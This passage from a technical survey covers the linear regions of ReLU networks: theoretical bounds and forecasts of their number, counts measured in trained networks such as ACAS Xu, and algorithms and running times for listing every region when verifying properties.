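The lower figure means that some choice of weights for this architecture produces 2.6 × 10³² regions. A program that measured a billion regions per second would need about 8 × 10¹⁵ years for that network. The networks in ACAS Xu may have far fewer regions, because the table applies to every network of this shape, including one with all its weights set to zero, which has a single region. Even when the upper bound is large, enumeration may be infeasible or may finish in seconds, and counts measured in trained networks are usually far below the maximum.

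The maximum number of regions also depends on the input domain, which a bound for the whole space does not take into account. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, bound the number of regions that meet a small ball around one input. Their algorithm computes, layer by layer, a limit on how far each pre-activation can move from its value at the centre while the input stays in the ball. A neuron cannot switch if its value at the centre is further from zero than this limit. If C neurons might switch, the ball meets at most 2ᶜ regions, which is about a million for C = 20, even if the network has thousands of neurons. The limits become looser from layer to layer, so the method works best for small balls. Properties about small perturbations of a single input have such small domains, but a property of a controller such as ACAS Xu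 may cover a large part of the input space, and then it may be that most neurons might switch.

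## How many regions random and trained networks have

Some choices of weights give the ACAS Xu architecture at least 2.6 × 10³² regions, but trained networks seldom have anywhere near that many. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) counted 39,835 regions in a trained ACAS Xu network. A theorem by Hanin and Rolnick explains part of the difference. It bounds the average number of regions in a network with random weights, and the bound does not grow with depth.

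### The theorem and its conditions

Let the network have d inputs and N hidden neurons in any number of layers. Write z(x) for the pre-activation of a neuron and ∇z(x) for its gradient with respect to the input. Draw the weights and biases at random from a distribution that meets four conditions:

1. The weights have a joint probability density.
2. Any group of biases also has a density, given all the weights and the other biases.
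3. Gradients are moderate. For some constant C_grad, the mean of ‖∇z(x)‖ᵏ is at most C_gradᵏ for every neuron, every input x and every k ≥ 1.
4. Biases are spread out. For some constant C_bias, the density of any k biases, given all the other parameters, is at most C_biasᵏ.

Then there are constants T and δ₀, which depend on C_grad and C_bias, such that for every cube with sides longer than δ₀

(expected number of regions that meet the cube) / (volume of the cube) ≤ (TN)ᵈ / d!  if N ≥ d,

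and the same ratio is at most 2ᴺ if N ≤ d. The cube needs a minimum size because even a tiny cube meets one region, so the number of regions per unit volume has no limit as the cube shrinks.

The weights may depend on one another, so the theorem can apply to a network in the middle of training, but it doesn't cover tied weights, which convolutional layers have. Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for convolutional and residual networks but have not checked the details.

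The theorem bounds only the average number of regions over random networks. By Markov's inequality, at most one network in ten has more than ten times that average. The count barely varies among networks with one hidden layer, because a given number of hyperplanes in general position always makes the same number of pieces. It varies in deeper networks, and Hanin and Rolnick suspect that depth affects the spread of the counts more than their mean.

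### Counting crossings on a line

When a network has one input, its linear regions are intervals, and some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero at each boundary between them. The number of regions in an interval [a, b] is therefore at most one plus the number of crossings in it.

Write a neuron's pre-activation as g(x) + β, where β is its own bias. The neuron switches where the graph of g crosses the height −β. Now hold g fixed and add up the crossings over all possible heights. A straight piece of the graph that rises by 3 crosses each height once in a range of length 3, so it contributes 3 to the total. The whole graph contributes ∫|g′(x)| dx, the distance it travels up and down. If β has a density of at most C_bias, the expected number of crossings is at most C_bias times this distance, and the average slope is at most C_grad. Adding up the neurons gives

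E[number of regions in [a, b]] ≤ 1 + C_bias · C_grad · N · (b − a).

A neuron in a late layer can switch many times only if its graph repeatedly crosses the same height. This requires either steep slopes or many small wiggles with a bias that happens to fall among them. The folding networks of the previous section use steep slopes. Each copy of F triples the slope, so the gradients grow like 3ᵐ with the number of layers m, and no single C_grad bounds them at every depth.

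Such constructions are also fragile. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) tests a ReLU network that computes a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth using only 3n + 4 neurons. Most of the function's linear pieces disappeared when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to the network's weights and biases.

### More than one input

The proof for a cube with side δ counts corners. Every region that meets the cube has a corner in it, if we cut the region off at the cube's sides. Each corner lies on some k-dimensional face of the cube, at a point where exactly k neurons switch, and at most 2ᵏ regions meet there. An extension of the crossing argument shows that a k-dimensional face has on average at most C(N, k)(T₀δ)ᵏ such points, where T₀ is a constant. The cube has C(d, k) · 2ᵈ⁻ᵏ faces of dimension k, so the expected number of regions is at most

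2ᵈ · Σₖ C(d, k) · C(N, k) · (T₀δ)ᵏ,

where k runs from 0 to d. If N ≥ d and T₀δ ≥ 1, this is at most (8T₀δN)ᵈ/d!. Dividing by the volume δᵈ gives the theorem, with T = 8T₀.

The 8 comes from generous estimates and is raised to the power d in the bound, so with five inputs it alone multiplies the bound by 32,768. The theorem shows how the count grows with N and that depth does not matter, but its constants are too loose for planning a computation.

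### From the bound to a forecast

Hanin and Rolnick also suggest a simpler estimate, for which they give a heuristic argument but no proof. Over the whole input space, a random network should have about

Nᵈ / d!

regions on average. This is roughly r(N, d), the number for a single layer of N neurons, when N is much larger than d.

The argument assumes a standard random initialization, in which the variance of each weight is 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. The gradients of the pre-activations then have the same covariance in every layer. If the neurons in a layer are also nearly independent, a neuron in the tenth layer adds as many regions on average as a neuron in the first. Two networks with the same number of neurons should therefore have about the same number of regions, whatever their depths.

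This forecast does not involve a unit of length. Multiplying all biases by a constant c enlarges the pattern of regions by a factor of c but leaves their total number unchanged. It can change the number inside a fixed domain, and it changes the theorem's bound. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the biases start with a standard deviation of 0.001, so their density peaks at about 400. The upper bound from the crossing argument is then about 400 · C_grad · N regions per unit length, while the measured number on an entire line is close to N.

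If all biases are zero, the regions are cones with their tips at the origin. No finite C_bias exists in this case, so the theorem does not apply, but Hanin and Rolnick prove that setting a network's biases to zero never increases its total number of regions.

At initialization, C_grad is moderate if the layers are wide compared with the depth, but it may not stay moderate during training, because the weights can grow and the biases can cluster. Hanin and Rolnick believe that C_grad stays bounded in very wide networks, whose training is almost linear, though they have not verified every detail of the argument. For ordinary networks, the evidence comes from experiments.

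### Counts on lines and planes

Most of these experiments use MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along lines through the origin and a random training image. Before training, the number of regions was close to N for every architecture. It dropped slightly early in training, then rose again, and stayed within a small factor of N while the networks reached test accuracies of 95 to 98 percent. The average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N.

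The predicted number of regions on a plane is N²/2 for a network of N neurons, which gives 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons. Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions on infinite planes through the origin and two training images, using five planes in each of ten training runs. The counts started near N²/2, dipped slightly during training and then recovered, as they did on lines.

Recognizing digits might not need many regions, so they also tried tasks where more regions should help. In one, they trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons on MNIST after replacing some of the labels with random ones, which the network can only memorize. The forecast for a line is 96 regions. Networks that memorized more labels had slightly more regions, but the count stayed near 96. For comparison, the previous section's maximum for one input is 33³ = 35,937 regions, and Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026)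 prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that this limit holds along any line, whatever the number of inputs.

In another task, a network of the same shape had to memorize random binary labels for random points in the plane. This network has only two inputs, so the count covers its whole input space. The forecast is 96²/2 = 4,608, which matched the counts before training. The number of regions rose during training, and rose more when there was more to memorize, until the task became too hard for the network to learn. With 5,000 points, no learning rate raised the count beyond a small multiple of its starting value. Changing the scale of the initial weights also had little effect.

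Except for the networks with two inputs, all these counts are for lines and planes, so little can be inferred from them about the number of regions in the full input space. An MNIST network with 96 neurons has fewer neurons than inputs, so the theorem allows 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, regions per unit volume. With few inputs, the forecast is much smaller than 2ᴺ. It does not grow exponentially with depth, but it still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, since going from d − 1 to d inputs multiplies it by N/d. For 300 neurons, it is 45,000 with two inputs, 4.5 million with three, 2 × 10¹⁰ with five and 1.6 × 10¹⁵ with eight.

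### Full counts with 784 inputs

Serra and colleagues counted all the linear regions of some MNIST networks over the full set of inputs with pixel values between 0 and 1. They could do this because the networks had only 22 hidden neurons, split between two layers. For each of the 21 possible splits, they trained ten networks for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and recorded the average, smallest and largest count.

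The counts varied with the layer widths much as the upper bound does, and they were asymmetric between the two layers, as expected from the bottleneck effect. The theorem's bound does not reflect this asymmetry because it is 2²², about 4.2 million, for all 21 divisions, even though a network with widths 1 and 21 can have at most 23 regions. When there are more inputs than neurons, the layer widths are therefore a better guide to the count than N and d.

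Serra and colleagues also compared the counts with the networks' errors and found early signs that the number of regions is related to accuracy among networks with at least four neurons in each layer. Very narrow layers disrupt this relation because a network with one can have many regions and still classify badly.

### How training changes the regions

Training does not always produce the small changes that Hanin and Rolnick saw. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) compared supervised training with self-supervised methods, which learn from altered copies of the same image instead of labels. They counted regions on a plane through three images from different classes. For a given dataset, all methods used the same main network, so its number of neurons did not vary.

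| Training method | MNIST: regions | MNIST: mean area | MNIST: accuracy | FashionMNIST: regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| classifier (supervised) | 12,817 | 0.116 | 88.0% | 78,178 |
| SimCLR (self-supervised) | 4,297 | 0.336 | 83.5% | 8,080 |
| SimSiam (self-supervised) | 3,653 | 0.399 | 79.2% | 10,731 |

On FashionMNIST, which contains images of clothing, the counts differ by a factor of almost ten, so a forecast based on N alone cannot be right for both networks. The counts also changed more during training than in the earlier experiments. With SupCon, a supervised method, the count on MNIST rose by 137 percent in the first ten epochs and later fell slightly.

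Muthivhi and van Zyl also trained networks with five layers of 64 neurons on a toy problem with two inputs. The forecast for networks of this size is about 51,000 regions over the whole plane, but they counted 9,232 for a classifier and 3,602 for a self-supervised network. Multiplying each count by the mean region area gives a total of only about six square units, so the counts may be far below the forecast because they cover only a small part of the plane.

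Harder tasks can also reduce the count. Qi and colleagues trained small networks on points with random labels and listed every region in a bounded domain, in two and more dimensions. Networks trained on more points had markedly fewer regions. In the hardest cases, the network had often also failed to form a useful decision boundary (the border between inputs that it assigns to different classes). This failure may explain why the result seems to contradict the memorization experiments of Hanin and Rolnick, where more memorization meant more regions, since that trend also broke down when learning failed. A low count may therefore be a sign of poor training, and a network that takes little computation to analyse is not necessarily a good one.

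Training also moves the regions around. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) derives a formula for how many region boundaries a line segment crosses in a random network, which accurately predicts the counts between held-out data points at initialization. After training, the counts change by different amounts for segments within one class, between two classes and away from the data. The same paper cites earlier work in which regions moved away from the data points late in training and gathered near the decision boundary. If the property concerns which class the network chooses, the edge of the violating set is part of the decision boundary, so a domain around that edge could contain more regions than its size suggests.

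*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier findings that many regions of trained networks have similar affine functions, and that training options affect both the number and the size of the regions. An exact sum can merge two regions only if their functions are identical, so similar functions do not shorten it. Training a network to have fewer regions, as that paper does to speed up optimization, would shorten the sum.

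### The forecast against published counts

Yarbrough and colleagues published full counts for eight networks with one to eight inputs. Their tool, Hyperlyve, proves that a system is stable by checking, region by region, that a ReLU network is a Lyapunov function, meaning its value falls along every path the system can take. Hyperlyve counts full-dimensional activation regions inside a bounded domain, so its counts are values of M.

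The last column of the table inverts the forecast, giving the number of neurons that a single layer in general position would need for about as many regions.

| Network | Inputs d | Neurons N | Forecast Nᵈ/d! | Regions counted | Equivalent neurons in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index (database index) | 1 | 640 | 640 | 236 | 235 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 | 1,064 | 566,048 | 280,217 | 748 |
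| Lorenz (Lyapunov function) | 3 | 48 | 18,432 | 8,222 | 37 |
| Stanford Bunny (3D shape) | 3 | 48 | 18,432 | 31,168 | 57 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 300 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 39,835 | 22 |
| SIS6 (Lyapunov function) | 6 | 24 | 265,421 | 284 | 8 |
| LunarLander (landing controller) | 8 | 128 | 1.8 × 10¹² | 734 | 9 |
| Rejoin (flight controller) | 8 | 512 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6,370,164 | 29 |

For networks with up to three inputs, the forecast number of regions is within a factor of three of the number counted. For networks with more inputs, the forecast is too high, by a factor of about 500,000 for ACAS Xu and 18 billion for Rejoin.

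The input domain is an obvious suspect, since the forecast is for the whole space. Unfortunately, Yarbrough and colleagues do not state the domains for the six networks that they took from other sources, including TaxiNet, the Bunny, ACAS Xu and Rejoin. They do not report the number of unstable neurons either. (*Reachable Polyhedral Marching*, an earlier tool, gives another figure for TaxiNet. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) reports about 100,000 regions for the network together with the motion of the aircraft, but this is a different function and perhaps a different domain.)

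Restricting the domain can reduce the number of regions. The small network from the first section has four regions on the unit square. On the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 0.4, x₁ + x₂ − 1 is always negative, so the first neuron never switches and only two regions remain.

The effect becomes much stronger with more inputs. If only a fraction p of the neurons can switch inside the domain, the forecast for d inputs is multiplied by about pᵈ. With p = 0.1, it falls by a factor of 100 for two inputs and 100 million for eight. According to the last column of the table, the counts for ACAS Xu, LunarLander and Rejoin match the forecast if only 6 to 7 percent of the neurons could switch. That would be enough to explain the gaps, though the true percentages may be higher. In ACAS Xu, at least 16 neurons must be able to switch, since 15 neurons have only 32,768 patterns, fewer than the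 regions counted. Training may also have reduced the counts, and we cannot separate the two causes using the published figures.

Yarbrough and colleagues give the input domains for some of their stability problems. For a robot arm with four inputs, each between −π/8 and π/8, a network of 42 neurons has 3,010 regions, compared with a forecast of about 130,000. Another series models an epidemic using networks of 24 neurons, where each input is the infection level in one community, between 0 and 1. With 3 inputs the network has 85 regions, while a single layer of 24 neurons in general position would have 2,325. With 10 inputs it has 107, while the single layer would have 4.5 million.

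These networks have few regions because all the hyperplanes of the first layer pass through the origin. A Lyapunov function must be zero at the system's resting point, so Yarbrough and colleagues set the biases of that layer to zero. In one of their examples with two inputs, eight neurons make 16 regions, the same number as eight lines through a point, whereas eight lines in general position make 37. In the epidemic model the origin is also a corner of the domain, so the domain covers only one of the 2ᵈ orthants around the origin, and many of the cones that start there lie entirely outside the domain.

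Trained networks can exceed the forecast of Nᵈ/d! regions. The network that represents the Stanford Bunny, a well-known 3D model of a rabbit, has 31,168 regions, 1.7 times the forecast. A single layer of 48 neurons can make at most 18,473, so this network gains regions from its depth, probably because it has to approximate a curved surface with many small flat pieces. The count is still far below the upper bound for a network of this shape, which is 697³, or about 340 million.

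### A forecast for a given network

To predict M for a particular network and domain, it makes sense to replace N with the number of neurons that can switch on or off in that domain. This takes four steps.

1. Find a lower and an upper limit for each neuron's pre-activation over the domain. For a box, interval arithmetic does this quickly. It takes the range of each input to a layer, adds up the smallest and largest possible contributions to each neuron, and passes the resulting ranges on to the next layer.
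2. Count the unstable neurons, whose lower limit is negative and whose upper limit is positive. Serra and Ramalingam note that some large networks have many stable neurons, which add no regions.
3. If s neurons are unstable, use the one-layer maximum r(s, d) as the forecast. The shorter formula sᵈ/d! is accurate only when s is much larger than d. For 24 neurons and 10 inputs it gives 17 million instead of 4.5 million, which is even more than the 2²⁴ possible patterns.
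4. Choose some random planes through the domain, count the regions on each, and compare the average with r(s, 2).

Interval arithmetic can overstate the number of unstable neurons, because it treats the inputs to a layer as independent. Suppose a first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(1 − x) for x between 0 and 1, and a neuron in the second layer adds them and subtracts 1/2. The sum is always 1, so this neuron is always active. But interval arithmetic uses only the range of each term, which is 0 to 1, so it gives the neuron a range of −1/2 to 3/2 and classes it as unstable. Serra and Ramalingam describe how to find the exact limits by solving an optimization problem with yes-or-no variables for each neuron. This takes longer, but it also works when the domain is a general polytope.

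Even with exact limits, r(s, d) is often too high, because the boundaries of two unstable neurons may cross outside the domain or not at all. Counting regions on the planes helps correct this. Suppose a network with five inputs has 60 unstable neurons, so r(60, 5) is about 6 million, and the planes have 254 regions on average. Since r(22, 2) = 254, the network behaves on these planes like a single layer of 22 neurons, and r(22, 5) = 35,443 is a better forecast. It may be somewhat too low, because a boundary that passes through the domain can miss a particular plane. An error in the plane count also affects the forecast more as the number of inputs grows. If the count is off by a factor of 2, the forecast is off by a factor of about 2^(d/2), which is 16 for eight inputs.

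When a network has many inputs, planes show too little of the input space, and it is better to sample the activation patterns themselves. Serra and Ramalingam do this with random parity constraints. Each constraint requires that an even (or odd) number of neurons in a random subset be active, which rules out about half of all patterns. If it usually takes about r constraints to rule out every pattern, the network has roughly 2ʳ regions. The method gives lower bounds that hold with a known probability. On the MNIST networks with 22 hidden neurons, it was considerably faster than counting every region and gave numbers of a similar order of magnitude.

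## Listing the regions of a given network

A forecast gives the rough size of M, but computing the violating volume requires the regions themselves, each with its inequalities and affine map. Testing all 2ᴺ activation patterns is infeasible except for tiny networks. Practical methods start from regions that exist and work outwards or inwards from them, so they rarely test an empty pattern.

For example, we can add a second layer to the two neurons from the first section, whose boundaries are the diagonals of the unit square. The new layer has one neuron with pre-activation h₁ + h₂ − 1/2, which switches where the old output y equals 1/2. This boundary cuts the top, bottom and right triangles in two and leaves the left one whole, making seven regions.

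### Cutting the domain layer by layer

The most direct method follows the order of the network's own computation.

1. Start with the whole domain D as the only region.
2. Take the first neuron of the first layer and find the smallest and largest values of its pre-activation on the region. Each takes one linear program, that is, the optimization of a linear function under linear inequalities.
3. If the smallest value is negative and the largest positive, cut the region in two along the neuron's hyperplane. Otherwise leave it whole and note the neuron's state.
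4. Repeat with the next neuron on every piece.
5. At the end of the layer, work out for each piece the affine map from the input to the layer's outputs. Compose it with the next layer's weights, which gives that layer's hyperplanes on this piece, and continue from step 2.

In the example, the first neuron cuts the square and the second cuts both halves. On the top triangle, h₁ is x₁ + x₂ − 1 and h₂ is 0, so the third neuron's pre-activation is x₁ + x₂ − 3/2. This ranges from −1/2 to 1/2, so the neuron cuts the triangle. On the left triangle the pre-activation is −1/2 throughout, so the neuron does not cut it. The method makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 tests.

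Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, use a test that takes slightly less computation. It solves one linear program to check whether the hyperplane meets the region at all. When the weights are not in general position, a hyperplane that only touches a corner of the region can also pass this test and produce a piece with no volume.

After each neuron is processed, every piece contains at least one final region, so there are never more than M pieces. Listing the regions of a network with N hidden neurons therefore takes at most N tests per region, or NM in total. Most networks take fewer, since there are few pieces at the start.

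A program that finishes each layer before starting the next gives no result until the whole domain has passed through the network. Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) raise this objection against all methods of this kind in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, but a program can instead follow one piece down to the last layer before returning to the others. It then produces finished regions from the start and stores only the pieces on its current branch. It reaches every region exactly once, so it needs no record of the regions it has visited.

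### Walking from region to region

The second method starts inside one region and crosses its facets. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* gives a version for deep networks.

1. Choose a point in the domain, run it through the network and read off its activation pattern. The point should not lie on a boundary.
2. Write down the region's inequalities, one for each hidden neuron plus those of the domain. Scale them to a common length and delete duplicates.
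3. Find the facets. For each inequality aᵢx ≤ bᵢ, drop it and maximize aᵢx under the others. If the maximum exceeds bᵢ, the inequality was holding the region in, so it defines a facet. If not, it is redundant.
4. For each facet that is not part of the domain's own boundary, flip the neuron behind it to get the neighbour's pattern.
5. If the pattern is new, record it and add it to the queue. Take the next pattern from the queue and return to step 2, until the queue is empty.

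The example starts at (0.8, 0.9), where the first and third neurons are active (pattern 101). The neurons' inequalities are x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 3/2. The first is redundant because the third implies it, and the other two define facets. Flipping the third neuron leads to the rest of the top triangle. Flipping the second leads to pattern 111 in the right triangle, where the third neuron's inequality changes to 2x₁ > 3/2. The two versions of this inequality agree on the shared line x₁ = x₂, so the third neuron's boundary changes direction there but remains continuous.

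In exact arithmetic the walk reaches every region. A segment from a point inside the starting region to a point inside any other region stays in D because D is convex. We can shift its ends slightly so that it avoids all corners and edges where more than two regions meet. The segment then passes from region to region through facets, and the walk crosses every facet.

But flipping one neuron is not always enough. The network of Stargalla and colleagues from the first section has two first-layer neurons with pre-activations x₂ and −x₂, and two second-layer neurons that copy their outputs. Crossing the line x₂ = 0 downwards from the wedge 0 < x₂ < x₁ flips four neurons at once, changing the pattern from 110010 to 101001. A walk that flips single neurons finds only empty patterns on the other side. If it starts above the line, it finds three of the five full-dimensional regions and stops with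 no sign of an error. RPM avoids this by keeping each neuron's state unless the neuron's hyperplane coincides with the crossed facet or its pre-activation is zero throughout the old region. For those neurons, it works out the new inequality and chooses the state that puts the neighbour on the correct side.

The walk solves up to N linear programs per region, so it again solves at most about NM in total, but each involves all N inequalities. In the RPM experiments, a quick preliminary check with a bounding box removed as many as 90 percent of the redundant inequalities. Xu and colleagues replace step 3 with a test that flips each neuron in turn and checks whether the resulting set is empty.

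Hyperlyve, the tool of Yarbrough and colleagues, combines walking with cutting. It walks among the pieces into which the first layer cuts the domain, then separately inside each of those among the pieces cut by the second layer, and so on. Within each parent region, the current layer's hyperplanes are flat and the same for all pieces, so no later neuron can change unexpectedly. Hyperlyve tests only the inequalities from the current layer and the parent's few facets. In ACAS Xu, for example, these come from 50 neurons and a handful of facets instead of 300 neurons.

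After each crossing, Hyperlyve solves one linear program to find the largest ball that fits in the new piece. If a ball fits, the geometry program Qhull computes all of the piece's facets and corners together. For m inequalities and d inputs, this step can take time proportional to m^⌊d/2⌋ in the worst case, so Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programs to become the better choice as the number of inputs grows. Different parents share no regions, so many processors can work on them without a shared list.

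### How many neighbours a region has

A region has one inequality per neuron, but few of these inequalities define facets. Gaines and Bi (2026) state in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, for almost all weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs, whatever the network's width and depth. A network with five inputs and 300 neurons would therefore average at most ten neighbours per region.

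The proof is by induction, adding one neuron at a time. Let F be the number of facets between regions. Each facet belongs to two regions, so the average number of neighbours is 2F/M, and the claim is F ≤ dM. Suppose the claim holds for a network with M′ regions and F′ facets, and add a neuron to the last layer. The neuron's boundary is a bent hyperplane, flat within each old region. Suppose it has p flat pieces, which meet along q edges.

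- Each flat piece cuts one old region in two, so M = M′ + p.
- Each flat piece is a new facet, and each edge cuts one old facet in two, so F = F′ + p + q.

In the example, the third neuron's boundary has three segments and two bends. Four facets separated the original four triangles, so adding the boundary gives 4 + 3 = 7 regions and 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 facets. Each region has about 2.6 neighbours on average.

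The bent hyperplane is a space of dimension d − 1, and q edges divide it into p pieces. If the claim holds there, then q ≤ (d − 1)p, so F ≤ dM′ + p + (d − 1)p = d(M′ + p) = dM.

That last step is sound for one hidden layer, where the boundary is flat, and for two inputs, where the boundary is a curve with at most as many bends as segments. But it can fail for deeper networks with three or more inputs. Suppose 30 first-layer neurons divide the cube with sides from 0 to 10 into 1,000 unit cubes. From their outputs, one second-layer neuron can form the sum of three zigzags, one in each coordinate, that each rise from −1 to 1 or fall from 1 to −1 over every unit interval. The sum is zero on a hexagon through the middle of each unit cube. The hexagon crosses all six faces, so each half of a unit cube has seven facets. Excluding facets on the sides of the domain, the 2,000 regions have 6.4 neighbours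 on average, which is more than 2d = 6. A small change to the weights does not alter this.

The figure of 2d is therefore not guaranteed, but it is well supported as a typical value. Gaines and Bi listed all regions of trained networks with two to five inputs, up to four hidden layers and up to 16 neurons per layer, and the average number of neighbours per region was always below 2d. It was 9.80 for the largest network, which had five inputs and about five million regions. Regions containing training data tended to have more neighbours than others, so listing the regions of a domain close to the data may take somewhat more computation per region.

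The neighbour lists in a walk are therefore short, and finding them takes most of the time. With about 2d neighbours per region, the program looks up about 2dM patterns, of which only M are new. But if it tests every neuron's inequality separately, a network like ACAS Xu, with 300 neurons and about 40,000 regions, requires 12 million linear programs, and some 97 percent of them only show that an inequality is redundant.

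### Integer programming

The third method describes the whole network in one optimization problem and leaves the search to a general solver. Serra and colleagues give each neuron a variable z that can only be 0 or 1 and that records whether the neuron is active. If g is the neuron's pre-activation, its constraints are

g = h − h′,  0 ≤ h ≤ Hz,  0 ≤ h′ ≤ H′(1 − z).

When z = 1, h′ must be zero, so h = g and g cannot be negative. When z = 0, h must be zero and g cannot be positive. In both cases h is the neuron's output, ReLU(g), which enters the constraints of the next layer. The constants H and H′ must be at least as large as the maximum values of h and h′. With the inequalities of the domain D included, every input in D gives a solution whose z values are its activation pattern. The number of regions is then the number of different combinations of z.

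When g = 0, z may be either 0 or 1, so this count can exceed the number of regions. For example, suppose three neurons have the pre-activations x₁, x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ on a square around the origin. Their boundaries are three lines through the origin, which divide the square into six regions. But all three pre-activations are zero at the origin, so all eight combinations of z are solutions, and the count is eight.

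Serra and colleagues handle ties by adding a variable f that cannot exceed the output of any active neuron. The solver maximizes f, and the count includes only combinations for which f can be positive. The three neurons cannot all be positive, since their pre-activations add up to zero, so the pattern 111 is no longer counted. The pattern 000 is still counted even though it occurs only at the origin, because it has no active neuron to limit f. The count is now seven, the number of activation regions including flat ones, while M is six. Also requiring h′ ≥ f for inactive neurons would remove 000, but it would also remove any full-dimensional region on which some pre-activation is constantly zero, such as the wedge in the network of Stargalla and colleagues.

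The solver finds all combinations by branch and bound. It first lets every z take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. It then fixes the variables one at a time and abandons a branch when no solution is left in it. After finding the first optimum, it continues through the same search tree to collect the remaining solutions.

If the solver fixed the variables in layer order, its tree would be the same as in the first method, with at most N branchings per region. But solvers set their own order, and when they fix a late neuron before earlier ones, they can spend a long time on a branch that contains no region. The work per region therefore has no comparable limit. Small values of H and H′ reduce this wasted work, and Serra and Ramalingam show that the smallest valid values give the tightest linear approximation of each single ReLU. They also add inequalities between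 layers that express the bias rules they used to tighten their upper bound.

The method suits networks with many inputs and few neurons, such as the digit classifiers of Serra and colleagues, because the search branches on neurons and never computes corners. The solver lists only the patterns, so computing the violating volume also requires deriving each region's inequalities from the weights.

### Sampling regions, and a lower bound on their number

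A much simpler way to find regions is to draw random inputs and record their patterns. Balestriero and LeCun compared this with their exact method on single layers with random weights, giving both the same computing time. With two input dimensions, sampling found all 127 regions of a layer with 128 neurons and 96 percent of the 631 regions of a layer with 256. With four dimensions and 64 to 256 neurons, it found 73 to 78 percent. With eight dimensions and 128 neurons, it found 136,748 of 386,566 regions, or 35 percent.

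Sampling takes about 1/v samples to hit a region that fills a fraction v of the domain, so it finds large regions quickly. But a region one tenth as wide as the domain in every direction takes about 100 samples with two inputs and 100 million with eight, so the number of samples needed to find small regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The missing 65 percent of regions may hold far less than 65 percent of the volume, since sampling is more likely to miss small regions, but we can't tell exactly how much without the full list.

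MIPBound, Serra and Ramalingam's parity-constraint method from the previous section, avoids finding most of the regions. Each run adds random parity constraints to the integer program until no activation pattern satisfies them all, and the results of many runs give a lower bound on the number of regions.

Suppose a network has at most 2ʲ patterns. Each one satisfies a random parity constraint with probability 1/2, so after j + 1 constraints the average number of surviving patterns is at most 1/2. The chance that any survive is then at most 1/2 too. If patterns survive in clearly more than half of the runs, the network probably has more than 2ʲ of them. With i runs, of which a fraction 1/2 + δ had survivors, the probability attached to this bound is

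1 − (e^(2δ) / (1 + 2δ)^(1 + 2δ))^(i/2).

If patterns survive in every run, 28 runs are enough to reach the 99.5 percent probability that Serra and Ramalingam aimed for. They report the largest bound that holds with a probability of at least 95 percent. With 28 runs, this requires patterns to survive in at least 25. For example, if patterns survived 12 constraints in 25 of 28 runs, the network would have more than 2¹¹ = 2,048 regions with a probability of 97 percent.

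One run needs only one call to the solver. Whenever the solver finds a pattern, the program adds constraints until one excludes it, and then the solver continues. Each constraint involves only a few neurons (two to five in the experiments), which keeps the problem easy to solve. Such short constraints keep the bound valid but weaken it, because they tend to keep or exclude similar patterns together. MIPBound was orders of magnitude faster than an exact count for networks with many regions, but the exact count could be faster for those with fewer than about 4,000. A high bound can show in advance that listing every region is infeasible, but the list may still be long when the bound is low.

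### Published running times

Yarbrough and colleagues timed three programs, RPM, Hyperlyve and Relucent, that return the inequalities of every region. Relucent appears to be the software behind Gaines and Bi's paper, whose algorithm solves one linear program per neuron in every region. The tests ran on a 64-core processor with a limit of one hour. All times are in seconds.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
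|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 640 | 2.7 | 105.2 | 4.6 |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 77.6 |
| Lorenz | 3 | 48 | wrong result | 19.8 | 4.8 |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 48 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| SIS6 | 6 | 24 | wrong result | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 940.2 |

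Hyperlyve listed the 6.4 million regions of the Rejoin network in under 16 minutes, at almost 6,800 regions per second. The paper's headline 150-fold speed-up is over Relucent on ACAS Xu. The speed-up over RPM on the same network is 44-fold. Hyperlyve took at least 4.6 seconds on every network, so one of the older programs was faster on three of the networks with few regions. The paper does not report how many cores the other two programs used, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the better algorithm from that of using many cores.

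The time per region varies greatly with the network. In the RPM paper's tests, a network for ten time steps of an oscillator had 33,946 regions and took 16 minutes on a 2013 laptop, or about 0.03 seconds per region. The aircraft-taxiing system had 93,298 regions and took 44 hours on a desktop computer, or 1.7 seconds per region. A forecast of M is therefore not enough to predict the running time. Timing the network's first thousand regions is a better guide.

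Gaines and Bi spent up to twelve hours on 32 processors for their largest networks, and they stopped two searches after eight million regions. One was on a network that predicts house prices from eight inputs with a single layer of 128 neurons. The formula for one layer in general position gives this network about 1.5 × 10¹² regions over the whole input space, so the search had found roughly one in every 190,000 of them.

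A walk that only checks whether a network violates a property can stop at the first violating region. RPM found a violation in 0.01 seconds on two ACAS Xu networks that break a safety property, but took 20 and 32 seconds on two networks that satisfy it. Computing the total violating volume requires the complete list of regions, though a walk that stops early still gives a correct part of the sum.

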